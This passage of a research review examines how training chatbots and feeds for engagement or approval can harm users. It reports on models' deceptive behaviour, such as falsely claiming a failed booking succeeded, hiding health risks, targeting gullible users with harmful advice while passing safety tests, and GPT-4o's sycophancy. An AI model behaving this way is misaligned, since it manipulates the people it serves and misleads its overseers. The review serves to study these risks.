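If calm music is worth 10 to the listener and the singer 8, the listener must look more than five recommendations ahead to steer the feed, or more than ten if the singer is worth 9. Steering is therefore hardest when the two are close in value, although that is also when the listener loses least by giving up. Listeners who don't look that far ahead accept whatever the feed recommends, and it continues to serve the company's objective.

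A button for showing disinterest would help, even if using it took some effort. In the same example, a button that takes the listener 1 unit of effort per use reduces the required horizon from 5 to 3.5, because the listener can now signal a preference and still accept almost half of the singer's songs. A button that took less effort would reduce it further.

Chatbot users already have something like this button, since they can ask for short answers or blunt criticism. That should make a chatbot easier to steer than a feed, if its developer has trained it to follow such requests. But Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, and a person who doesn't notice flattery has no reason to ask for less of it. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot whose affirming replies prolong the conversation and delay progress.

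Shirali also remarks that the methods for training language models to follow instructions assume consistent preferences, meaning that people's choices reliably reflect what benefits them. The usual formula for fitting a reward model treats mistakes in those choices as random errors around a single true score. It has no term for an impulse that sways most judges in the same direction and that they would reject on reflection, so the reward model treats appeal to that impulse as quality.

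### From choosing a response to writing one

Because a language model writes its responses, it can produce something worse than anything in a feed's catalogue. Suppose, for example, that every response contains some help, h, and some temptation, t, with h + t = 1. Temptation is twice as engaging as help, so engagement is h + 2t. Help benefits the user and temptation harms them equally, so welfare is h − t.

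| Response | Help | Temptation | Engagement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Pure temptation | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A ranker that maximises engagement and can choose only between A and B picks B, which benefits the user, but less than A would. A generator with the same objective and no constraints produces pure temptation, which leaves the user worse off than no response at all. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's reflective self would then refuse to return. If the generator had to keep such a user, the most engaging response it could give would be an even mixture of help and temptation, with engagement of 1.5 and welfare of 0. The full loss therefore occurs only if the user misjudges the product or the training ignores whether people return.

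Developers do not normally leave a generator unconstrained. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the standard objective in RLHF is the average reward minus a penalty, which is a number β multiplied by the trained model's distance from the starting model. "Distance" here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two models spread their probabilities over possible responses. The ideal solution has a simple form:

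π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, r(x,y) is the reward for that response, and π*(y|x) is its probability after training. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. Training makes high-reward responses more likely than they were in the starting model. Because the rule divides the reward by β, a large β shrinks the differences between rewards and keeps the model close to where it started, while a small β magnifies those differences.

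Suppose the reward is engagement, and the starting model writes A 60% of the time, B 39% of the time and pure temptation 1% of the time. The rule then gives:

| | A | B | Pure temptation | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.43 |
| β = 1 | 55% | 43% | 2% | 0.39 |
| β = 1/4 | 35% | 51% | 14% | 0.17 |
| β = 1/8 | 7% | 23% | 70% | −0.62 |

With β = 1, the generator does less harm than the ranker that always picks B. Lowering β from 1/4 to 1/8 makes pure temptation the usual response. A developer who gradually relaxes the penalty might therefore see little change at first and then a large one.

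The penalty discourages purely tempting answers only because the starting model rarely wrote them, and it would discourage a rare and excellent answer just as strongly. Rafailov and colleagues give more technical reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and without the penalty a language model may collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer. The formula accounts for users' welfare only if the reward measures it.

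### A catalogue of billions

One objection is that large feeds have long been free of the limits of a small catalogue. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform choosing from an "ocean of content" to a party host who can bioengineer chips. A simple calculation supports the comparison. If items' temptation scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the most tempting of 9 items scores 0.9 on average, and the most tempting of 99 scores 0.99. With a billion items, the ranker's choice would be practically as tempting as the unconstrained generator's.

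*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) further supports treating the difference as one of degree. Besides penalised training, Shapira and colleagues analyse a simpler method, "best of N", in which a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The system is in effect a ranker, choosing from a catalogue that the language model writes on demand. They show that both methods reweight the starting model towards high-reward responses, and that raising N strengthens this reweighting much as lowering β does. If 1% of the starting model's responses are pure temptation, the best of 10 will be one of them about 10% of the time, and the best of 100 about 63% of the time.

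Shapira and colleagues also prove that either method makes a bad trait more common when that trait is over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring responses. Stronger optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create it. On this view, a chatbot and a feed go wrong for the same reason. They cite accounts that lapses in released products came from giving short-term preference signals too much weight.

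The objection is convincing for material that tempts nearly everyone, but weaker when the most tempting response depends on the person. If it depends on 30 yes-or-no facts about someone's situation, a catalogue needs about a billion items to cover every combination, and with 40 facts it needs about a trillion. No catalogue contains a reply about the quarrel a user had with a sister this morning, but a chatbot can write one as soon as the user describes it. Feeds also search their catalogues less thoroughly than the arithmetic implies. When a user opens X, for example, its software scores only a small preselected share of the available posts.

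However, people keep adding to a feed's catalogue, and many of them study what the algorithm promotes. Shirali lists these strategic creators among the steering model's omissions. A feed and its creators act like a slow generator that writes for audiences, while a chatbot writes for one person at a time. The difference is one of degree, but it is probably largest in private conversations about personal matters.

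### Systems that score better by changing their users

In the models so far, users' wants are fixed. Kirk and colleagues argued that a relationship with a chatbot can change what a user wants, but other researchers had already modelled this problem for recommender systems.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a system whose developers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become easier to predict. For example, a news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers. If the remaining readers are easier to predict, the outlet's recommender will seem to perform better.

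Simple training methods often miss the second route because changing users increases reward only later, and these methods optimise only immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues found that this protection is fragile. In one test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so cooperating lowered its reward in the current round and raised it in the next. They set the program to maximise only the current round's reward, and under ordinary training it learned to defect, as that objective requires. They then added a second layer of training that ran many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs now learned to cooperate, although their stated objective was still to maximise only the current round's reward.

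The same second layer had a similar effect in a toy news recommender, where predictions became accurate sooner and readers' interests changed faster and further. At low accuracy, the second layer caused less change than ordinary training, and it caused more only once accuracy passed 60%. A proposed fix was to rotate the programs among separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

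A company that keeps whichever version of a product does best in a long A/B test is arguably adding a second layer of this kind. Its engineers may train each version to optimise only for the next click or reply, but the test favours versions that change their users in profitable ways. The toy recommender cannot show how strong this effect would be in practice, because Krueger and colleagues built in the assumption that showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic.

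*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who gradually adopt tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. It compares a short-sighted recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with a far-sighted one, which maximises engagement over the whole series of recommendations. It also scores each recommender's choices by users' initial tastes.

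| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' initial tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The far-sighted recommender produced the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. The penalised version also took account of what users would have liked with their initial tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations, which removed most of the problem. It lost about 30% of the engagement, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, though few companies would give up that much willingly. They say they designed the simulation so that manipulation would appear. In it, people with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender gains by moving users towards those tastes.

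That comparison takes the users' initial tastes as one of its standards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* whether any such standard is satisfactory. They imagine Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories and would score the first one he sees at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores every later one at +100. If the system counts each score as Bob gives it, it is 100 points ahead after three steps, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead always converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a person's changed self would give higher scores in the long run than the original self ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by causing the change.

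Shortening the system's horizon is only a partial remedy. Standard RLHF scores single responses, so it does little to reward influencing someone gradually over many conversations. But a short horizon can still reward influence that works immediately. Clickbait attracts clicks at once and erodes trust in the platform later, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues find a flaw in each of eight ways of deciding which version of a person should count. If the initial self decides, a therapy chatbot optimised for what a client first wanted would go on encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the client might otherwise have come to question. If the final self decides, the system is free to do whatever wins the person over. They think ordinary RLHF resembles this second case, because judges rate a response after reading it, when flattery or a convenient omission may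 already have influenced them. The most cautious rule allows the system to act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as its doing nothing, so in Bob's case it would do nothing.

Manipulation and education can also have the same mathematical form. A child who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones could have the same scores as Bob, and most people would be glad that somebody insisted on the lessons. Carroll and colleagues accept that the formal structure alone may not be enough to determine which influence is legitimate.

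### Applying the models to real products

The models of feeds and changing preferences show that certain harms are possible, but none uses records of real users, and the amount of harm depends on numbers the researchers chose. In the example of help and temptation, changing welfare from h − t to h + t makes every response equally good, so the unconstrained generator does no harm even though its output is the same. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

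The results apply only to the extent that companies optimise for engagement or approval, and chatbot developers also train on other signals. Real training also only approximates the ideal solution in the formula, so a model may give responses much less tempting than the most tempting one, or arrive at that one in an unexpected way.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out which kind of content it has. It could survey a small sample of users and check whether satisfaction rises with session length. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. The platform could suggest a break, since people who still want to be there will carry on while those staying on impulse are likely to leave. It could count visitors as well as minutes, because longer visits by fewer people are a warning sign. A chatbot company could run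 all these checks, but it would have to interpret short sessions carefully, since people leave quickly both when an answer is good and when it is useless.

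## Experiments that train language models for engagement or approval

The formal models show how training for engagement or approval could go wrong, but not what a language model learns from it. To find out, researchers have trained models to please simulated audiences and then checked the text for lies and other problems. Several companies have tuned chatbots on the reactions of real users and published some of the results. The company tests are much larger and more realistic, but they mostly record whether people kept using the product.

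### Writing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write whatever an audience rewards, as many people on social media already do. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

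El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions of a message. The audience was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 20 personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona picked one version. El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the version most personas preferred. Text feedback does this too, but also trains the model to predict what the personas thought of both versions.

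El and Zou compared each trained model head-to-head with its original version on 1,024 new items per task. They report the gains as percentage points above 50%, the result expected if training had made no difference. The 6.3% increase in sales in their abstract therefore means that simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The experiment did not measure real purchases, and pitches chosen at that rate might sell much better than their rivals or hardly better at all.

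A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts for problems. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task | Model | Share of contests won | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
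| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The most striking figure in the abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, whose rate went from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's rate fell by more than a quarter on the same task but remained higher than Qwen's. Some other changes involve very few texts. For example, the number of Qwen's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 13. Populist language in campaign statements was much more common to begin with, and rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

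"Disinformation" is also defined narrowly, as any number or quantitative claim that GPT-4o found in a post but not in the source. This test caught a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. It would also flag a correct figure that the model writing the post had learned in training, and it would miss an invented quotation.

El and Zou use "Moloch's Bargain" to mean competitive success achieved by sacrificing alignment, but their abstract overstates the tradeoff in sales. It pairs the 6.3-point gain, which Llama achieved with rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which came from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%.

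The harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, and misrepresentation and populism again rose. But on average, election disinformation did not increase, posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common, and social media disinformation rose by 9%, compared with 71% in the first experiment.

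Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. The participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is almost exactly the same as the simulated result. The statistical test assumes 925 independent answers, but each person gave about 24, so it somewhat overstates the certainty.

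Deception can explain very little of that preference, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have been deceptive. The trained model must have become more persuasive mostly by other means, while also becoming slightly more deceptive. If so, a seller could probably remove the deceptive pitches and keep nearly all of the advantage, if it had a reason to look for them.

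### What models think people like

Simulated audiences are useful only if language models have a fair idea of what people respond to. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (September 2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues found that they often do not. They took 1.17 million answers that people had posted on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. They then asked models from four families (DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama) to write answers aimed at each level, and scored all the answers for logic (explicit claims and support), emotional appeal and memorable expression.

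When the models aimed for more engagement, they added evidence, causal explanations and numbered steps. Real answers that used explicit logic got slightly fewer votes, while those with emotional appeal or memorable expression got more. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the models' answers, and it ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95) but failed on real ones (−0.07). Given four real answers to a question, the models picked the most popular one between 8% and 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

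Zhang and colleagues' findings give some reason to doubt that El and Zou's simulated readers and voters behave like real ones, though El and Zou's sales experiment came out well with people. The findings are less reassuring about engagement optimisation, because Zhang and colleagues only prompted the models to be engaging. A company that trained a model on actual votes would push it towards emotion and memorable phrasing, however it wrote before. Even without retraining, Zhang and colleagues' method of cutting excess explanation and rewriting the gaps brought the models' answers about halfway to the real pattern.

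The vote data also have limits. Comparing answers to the same question controls for how many people saw the question, but an answer may still attract votes because it was posted early or its author is famous, regardless of the text. When 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones side by side, they preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of pairs, even though they usually thought the real one sounded more human. So what people choose in a careful comparison can differ from what they vote for while browsing. A company training a chatbot can use either kind of judgement, or it can use neither and measure whether users continue the conversation.

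### Chai's early tests

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, used a reward model to choose engaging replies, as described in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The company started with a 6-billion-parameter model trained further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made the model dull. Chai then trained the reward model on users' conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. The app generated several draft replies and sent the one that scored highest, a method called "best of N".

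In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of new users who came back, by more than 30%. Retention was harder to measure because it required following groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. The reward model improved as Irvine and colleagues gave it more data, and was still improving at 24 million examples.

The scoring rule counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure, even if it is a friendly good night after a pleasant hour. A reward model trained this way may learn to give lower scores to replies that let people leave. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer when they enjoy the conversation, which is often true, but they did not test whether users were glad of the extra time.

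Chai's researchers acknowledged in *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) that retention might not match what they were really interested in. They also measured engagement by the average time spent per visiting user.

### Meta's engagement loop

Meta has published a far more detailed account. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of a language model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight went to users between then and April 2025. Each round of development went roughly as follows:

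1. Meta sampled recent conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and limited any one character to 3% of the sample.
2. Trained annotators read a conversation, compared possible responses and ranked them by how engaging they were. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor responses.
3. Meta fitted a reward model to the annotators' choices. It trained separate models on live behaviour to predict, for example, whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.
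4. Existing models wrote several responses to each of many real prompts. Meta used the scores to select the best ones, with some help from the predictions of replies and thumbs-ups, and trained the new model to imitate them.
5. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write responses that the annotator-based reward model scored highly.
6. In a seven-day A/B test, Meta typically gave the new version to 10% of users and kept another 10% on the current one. Conversations with the deployed version then supplied data for the next round.

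The method was mostly ordinary RLHF, except that annotators judged which response was more engaging. They considered their answers carefully, so the training used reflective judgement to optimise for much the same goal as a social media feed.

Nie and colleagues measured success in two ways:

breadth = the share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged, averaged over all users in the group

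depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at all

They do not disclose which actions count as engagement. Suppose they counted messages, and four people sent 22 each while a fifth sent 2. Depth would be 18. If the fifth person stopped using the product, depth would rise to 22 although nobody had sent more messages. Breadth would fall, however, so reporting both measures guards against mistaking longer visits from fewer people for success, which Kleinberg and colleagues warned about.

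Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised both measures. The largest increase in breadth was 8.8%, and the largest in depth, from a different version, was 19.4%. These are relative changes, so a user who had engaged on 10% of days would now engage on about 10.9%. A week is also too short to show whether people tire of a new version.

Some of the gains probably came from a better product. Needless refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the model became less preachy and much better at staying in character. Letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7%. A later version, which also sent images without being asked and included other changes, added another 2.1%. The share of responses with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which could mean that the model was more pleasant to talk to or that it flattered users more.

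### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 was the exception. In the live test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. On users' conversations, the reward model had scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for the successful versions. On internal testers' conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 also used far more emojis.

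Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too heavily for an imperfect reward model, which gave high scores to responses that users did not find engaging. The penalty in the standard training rule is meant to limit this danger, among others. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

That limit keeps errors in the reward model from reducing engagement, but it doesn't protect users from harm caused by engagement itself. If version 12 had kept people talking by making them more dependent on it, it would have counted as a success in the A/B test.

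Meta had also considered using live behaviour as a reward in reinforcement learning, but Nie and colleagues found that the predictors were too easy to exploit. Users tend to give a thumbs-up when exchanging thanks and good nights at the end of a conversation, so the thumbs-up predictor learned to favour flattery. It also favoured long answers over clarifying questions, which users rarely reward. Meta used the predictors only to help select training examples. A company that wanted only engagement therefore had its own reasons to avoid the crudest measures of it.

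Even careful control of the reward did not remove every unwanted habit. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attribute this to the model's tendency to copy and exaggerate the style of earlier messages in a conversation. Alternatively, responses with emojis may also have had gushing wording, which the reward model could still score.

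Nie and colleagues describe the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being. They report many checks on safety, tone and formatting but no measure of user welfare, such as whether users felt less lonely, slept worse, saw less of their friends or wished they had spent less time on the app. The A/B tests therefore cannot establish whether the 19.4% increase in depth benefited anyone other than Meta.

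### The same loop in a recommender

Pinterest's recommender, which chooses images for users to browse and save, shows how similar the methods have become. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) wanted to train the recommender on whether people return in later weeks. That signal arrives too late and is hard to trace to any one recommendation, so they looked for behaviour within a visit that could stand in for it.

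Wang and colleagues studied people who had been using Pinterest on at most one day a week. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images predicted this change, and so did exploring from one image to related ones, which they call a "rabbit hole". Skimming many topics did not predict it after they controlled for how much a person had seen. People also came back sooner after longer visits, but this may be because keener users make both longer and more frequent visits.

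Pinterest then added new predictions to the weighted sum that ranks its images. An image gains points if it is likely to lead to saves or downloads later in the visit, and loses points if people tend to open it and leave within about a second. Another reward favours images that engage people in subjects new to them.

The three companies' experiments compare as follows:

| | Chai | Meta | Pinterest |
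|---|---|---|---|
| What the company changed | The choice among several draft replies | The model that writes the replies | The ranking of existing images |
| Main training signal | Users' behaviour, such as whether they replied | Annotators' choice of the more engaging reply | Users' behaviour later in the visit |
| Length of live tests | At least 12 hours for conversation length, 30 days for retention | 7 days | Usually 3–4 weeks |
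| Reported gains | Conversations up to 70% longer, retention up more than 30% | Breadth up to 8.8%, depth up to 19.4% | Visits with a meaningful action up 0.1–0.5% |

The chatbots' gains are many times larger than Pinterest's, which might mean that writing new text gives a company more influence over engagement than rearranging existing images. But early improvements are usually the easiest, and Chai began with a weak model and Meta with a new product, while Pinterest had spent years tuning its recommender. The companies also measured different things. A fair test would compare selecting content with generating it in one product, with both methods at a similar stage of development.

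When training its recommender, Pinterest rewarded an image for what happened later in the visit, whereas Meta's reinforcement learning scored one response at a time. Pinterest's first penalty for quickly abandoned images improved its home feed's overall figures, but longer tests showed that less active users were returning less often. Wang and colleagues fixed this by setting a different time limit for those users. They still defined long-term value as continued use, and apart from a fall in how often people hid or reported images, they offer little evidence about whether users were better off.

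### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A public example of the problem of approval is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, released over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

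The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory, more recent data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI published no figures and no test that removed the changes one at a time, so the contribution of each remains uncertain.

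OpenAI's automated tests before release were positive, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to check this impression. The company released the model based on the users' response and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had also become an important measure at OpenAI by that April. Four employees told the reporters that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version than to the others. Approval had influenced how OpenAI trained the model, and engagement may have influenced which version it released. Choosing a version this way resembles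 the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, but the April failure was simpler because the model only had to please people, not change them.

The flattery was easy to notice once the update had reached all users. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Milder flattery was harder to remove. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates that way. OpenAI kept the restored version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones.

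In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let personality problems block a launch. These tests address what went wrong in April. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction is a less certain remedy, because some people remained fond of GPT-4o for a long time. When OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026, users protested that its replacement was cold. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users, still used it every day. They are a small and self-selected group, but a survey of their long-term satisfaction would presumably have favoured the sycophantic model.

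OpenAI still faced commercial pressure after it released GPT-5 in August 2025, a model that was less validating and better at recognising distress. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Harm to a minority of users

An A/B test measures averages, so it can miss serious harm to a small number of users. Most people who used GPT-4o probably came to little harm, although lawsuits describe grave consequences for a few. Five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on users' ratings could produce a model that behaved well with nearly everyone but badly with a susceptible minority.

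In one experiment, researchers took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the risks. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

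The therapy setting tested whether the model would target susceptible users. Most of the simulated users gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a minority rewarded the model for encouraging drug use, violence or theft. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

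Suppose that harmful encouragement raises the share of positive ratings among the susceptible 2% of users from 50% to 90% and changes nothing for anyone else. The overall share rises by 0.8 percentage points, which is a respectable result for an A/B test, so a company that looked only at average ratings would see a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did little to reveal the problem. The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original, and some scored better.

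Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so it could give a company false confidence that the model was safe. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes left the model with subtler forms of manipulation that the filter had missed.

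Williams and colleagues designed the experiment so that simulated users would reward harmful advice. In practice, chatbots rarely receive a description of how gullible a vulnerable user is. They argue that these limitations matter less than they seem, because the result requires only a few real users whose ratings reward harm. Nobody has yet shown that a released chatbot learned to target people in this way, and average results like Meta's could not reveal it.

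Pinterest had to analyze its less active users separately to discover that its penalty was driving them away. A chatbot company could also separately analyze users who show signs of distress or dependence. But it would need a measure other than ratings or return visits, because the susceptible users in the simulation gave the harmful advice a thumbs-up.

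## Randomised trials on users of social media and chatbots

Tests run by companies such as Meta record whether people keep using a product. Academic researchers, sometimes with the companies' help, have run trials that also record whether users are lonely, what they know about the news, how they feel about political opponents, and whether they think they behaved well in a quarrel.

The best-known social media trials took a product away from people who already used it, or changed how it ranked posts. Most chatbot trials gave people a chatbot and varied how it behaved. Because these designs test different things, the results are harder to compare than their similar vocabulary makes it seem.

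### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 61% would accept less than $102. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of these people to deactivate, while the rest carried on as usual.

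Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with family and friends and some watching television alone. People who left knew less about current news. An index combining several measures of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations, although their dislike of the other party did not measurably fall. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 54th from the bottom. After the payments stopped, they used Facebook over a fifth less than those who had stayed.

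That last result suggests that some of the earlier use was habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested this in *Digital Addiction*, with about 2,000 Americans who let an app record their phone use. They paid one group for three weeks to spend less time on social media, YouTube and web browsers. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended. Another group got a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, but no money for cutting down. Over twelve weeks they used these apps about 16% less, or 22 minutes a day. People who spent as much time as they wanted would have had no reason to set a limit. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The figure depends on their model of habit, but it is a rare attempt to measure the gap between impulse and reflection that Kleinberg and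 colleagues assumed.

Before the 2020 presidential election, a larger team working with Meta repeated the deactivation trial on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The treated groups deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the comparison groups for one. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott et al., 2024) reports effects on polarisation close to zero. A companion paper on emotional state (2025) reports that a combined measure of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. These improvements in mood are small and in the same direction as the 2018 result.

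### Changing the feed

Deactivation removes friends' messages and event invitations along with the ranking algorithm, so it cannot show what the ranking does. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) isolated the ranking by asking 806 Twitter users about posts from their own feeds, some chosen by the engagement algorithm and some that would have appeared in time order. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in time order. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts, though they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. The audit therefore supports the complaint about political posts better than the general claim that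 engagement ranking gives people what they don't want.

In the autumn of 2020, researchers working with Meta tested whether changing people's feeds for three months would change their politics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts. Neither their polarisation nor their political knowledge changed detectably. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds lowered people's knowledge of the news but also had no detectable effect on polarisation. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a random share of 23,377 Facebook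 users. They could rule out effects on attitudes larger than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction.

These null results are weaker evidence that feeds are harmless than they seem. Each trial changed the feeds of individual participants, while their friends, newspapers and politicians remained in an environment that engagement ranking had already influenced for a decade. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison group did not see the usual ranking for part of the trial. The trials do show that three months of a different feed during a heated campaign is not enough to change most people's political attitudes.

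### Loneliness and advice

Chatbot researchers have studied loneliness more than politics. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, assigned people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale both for people who talked to the chatbot and for those who talked to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became about 5 points lonelier. Each of these four groups had only 37 to 58 people. The human partners were strangers from the same online labour market who were also paid to chat, and a good friend might have reduced loneliness more.

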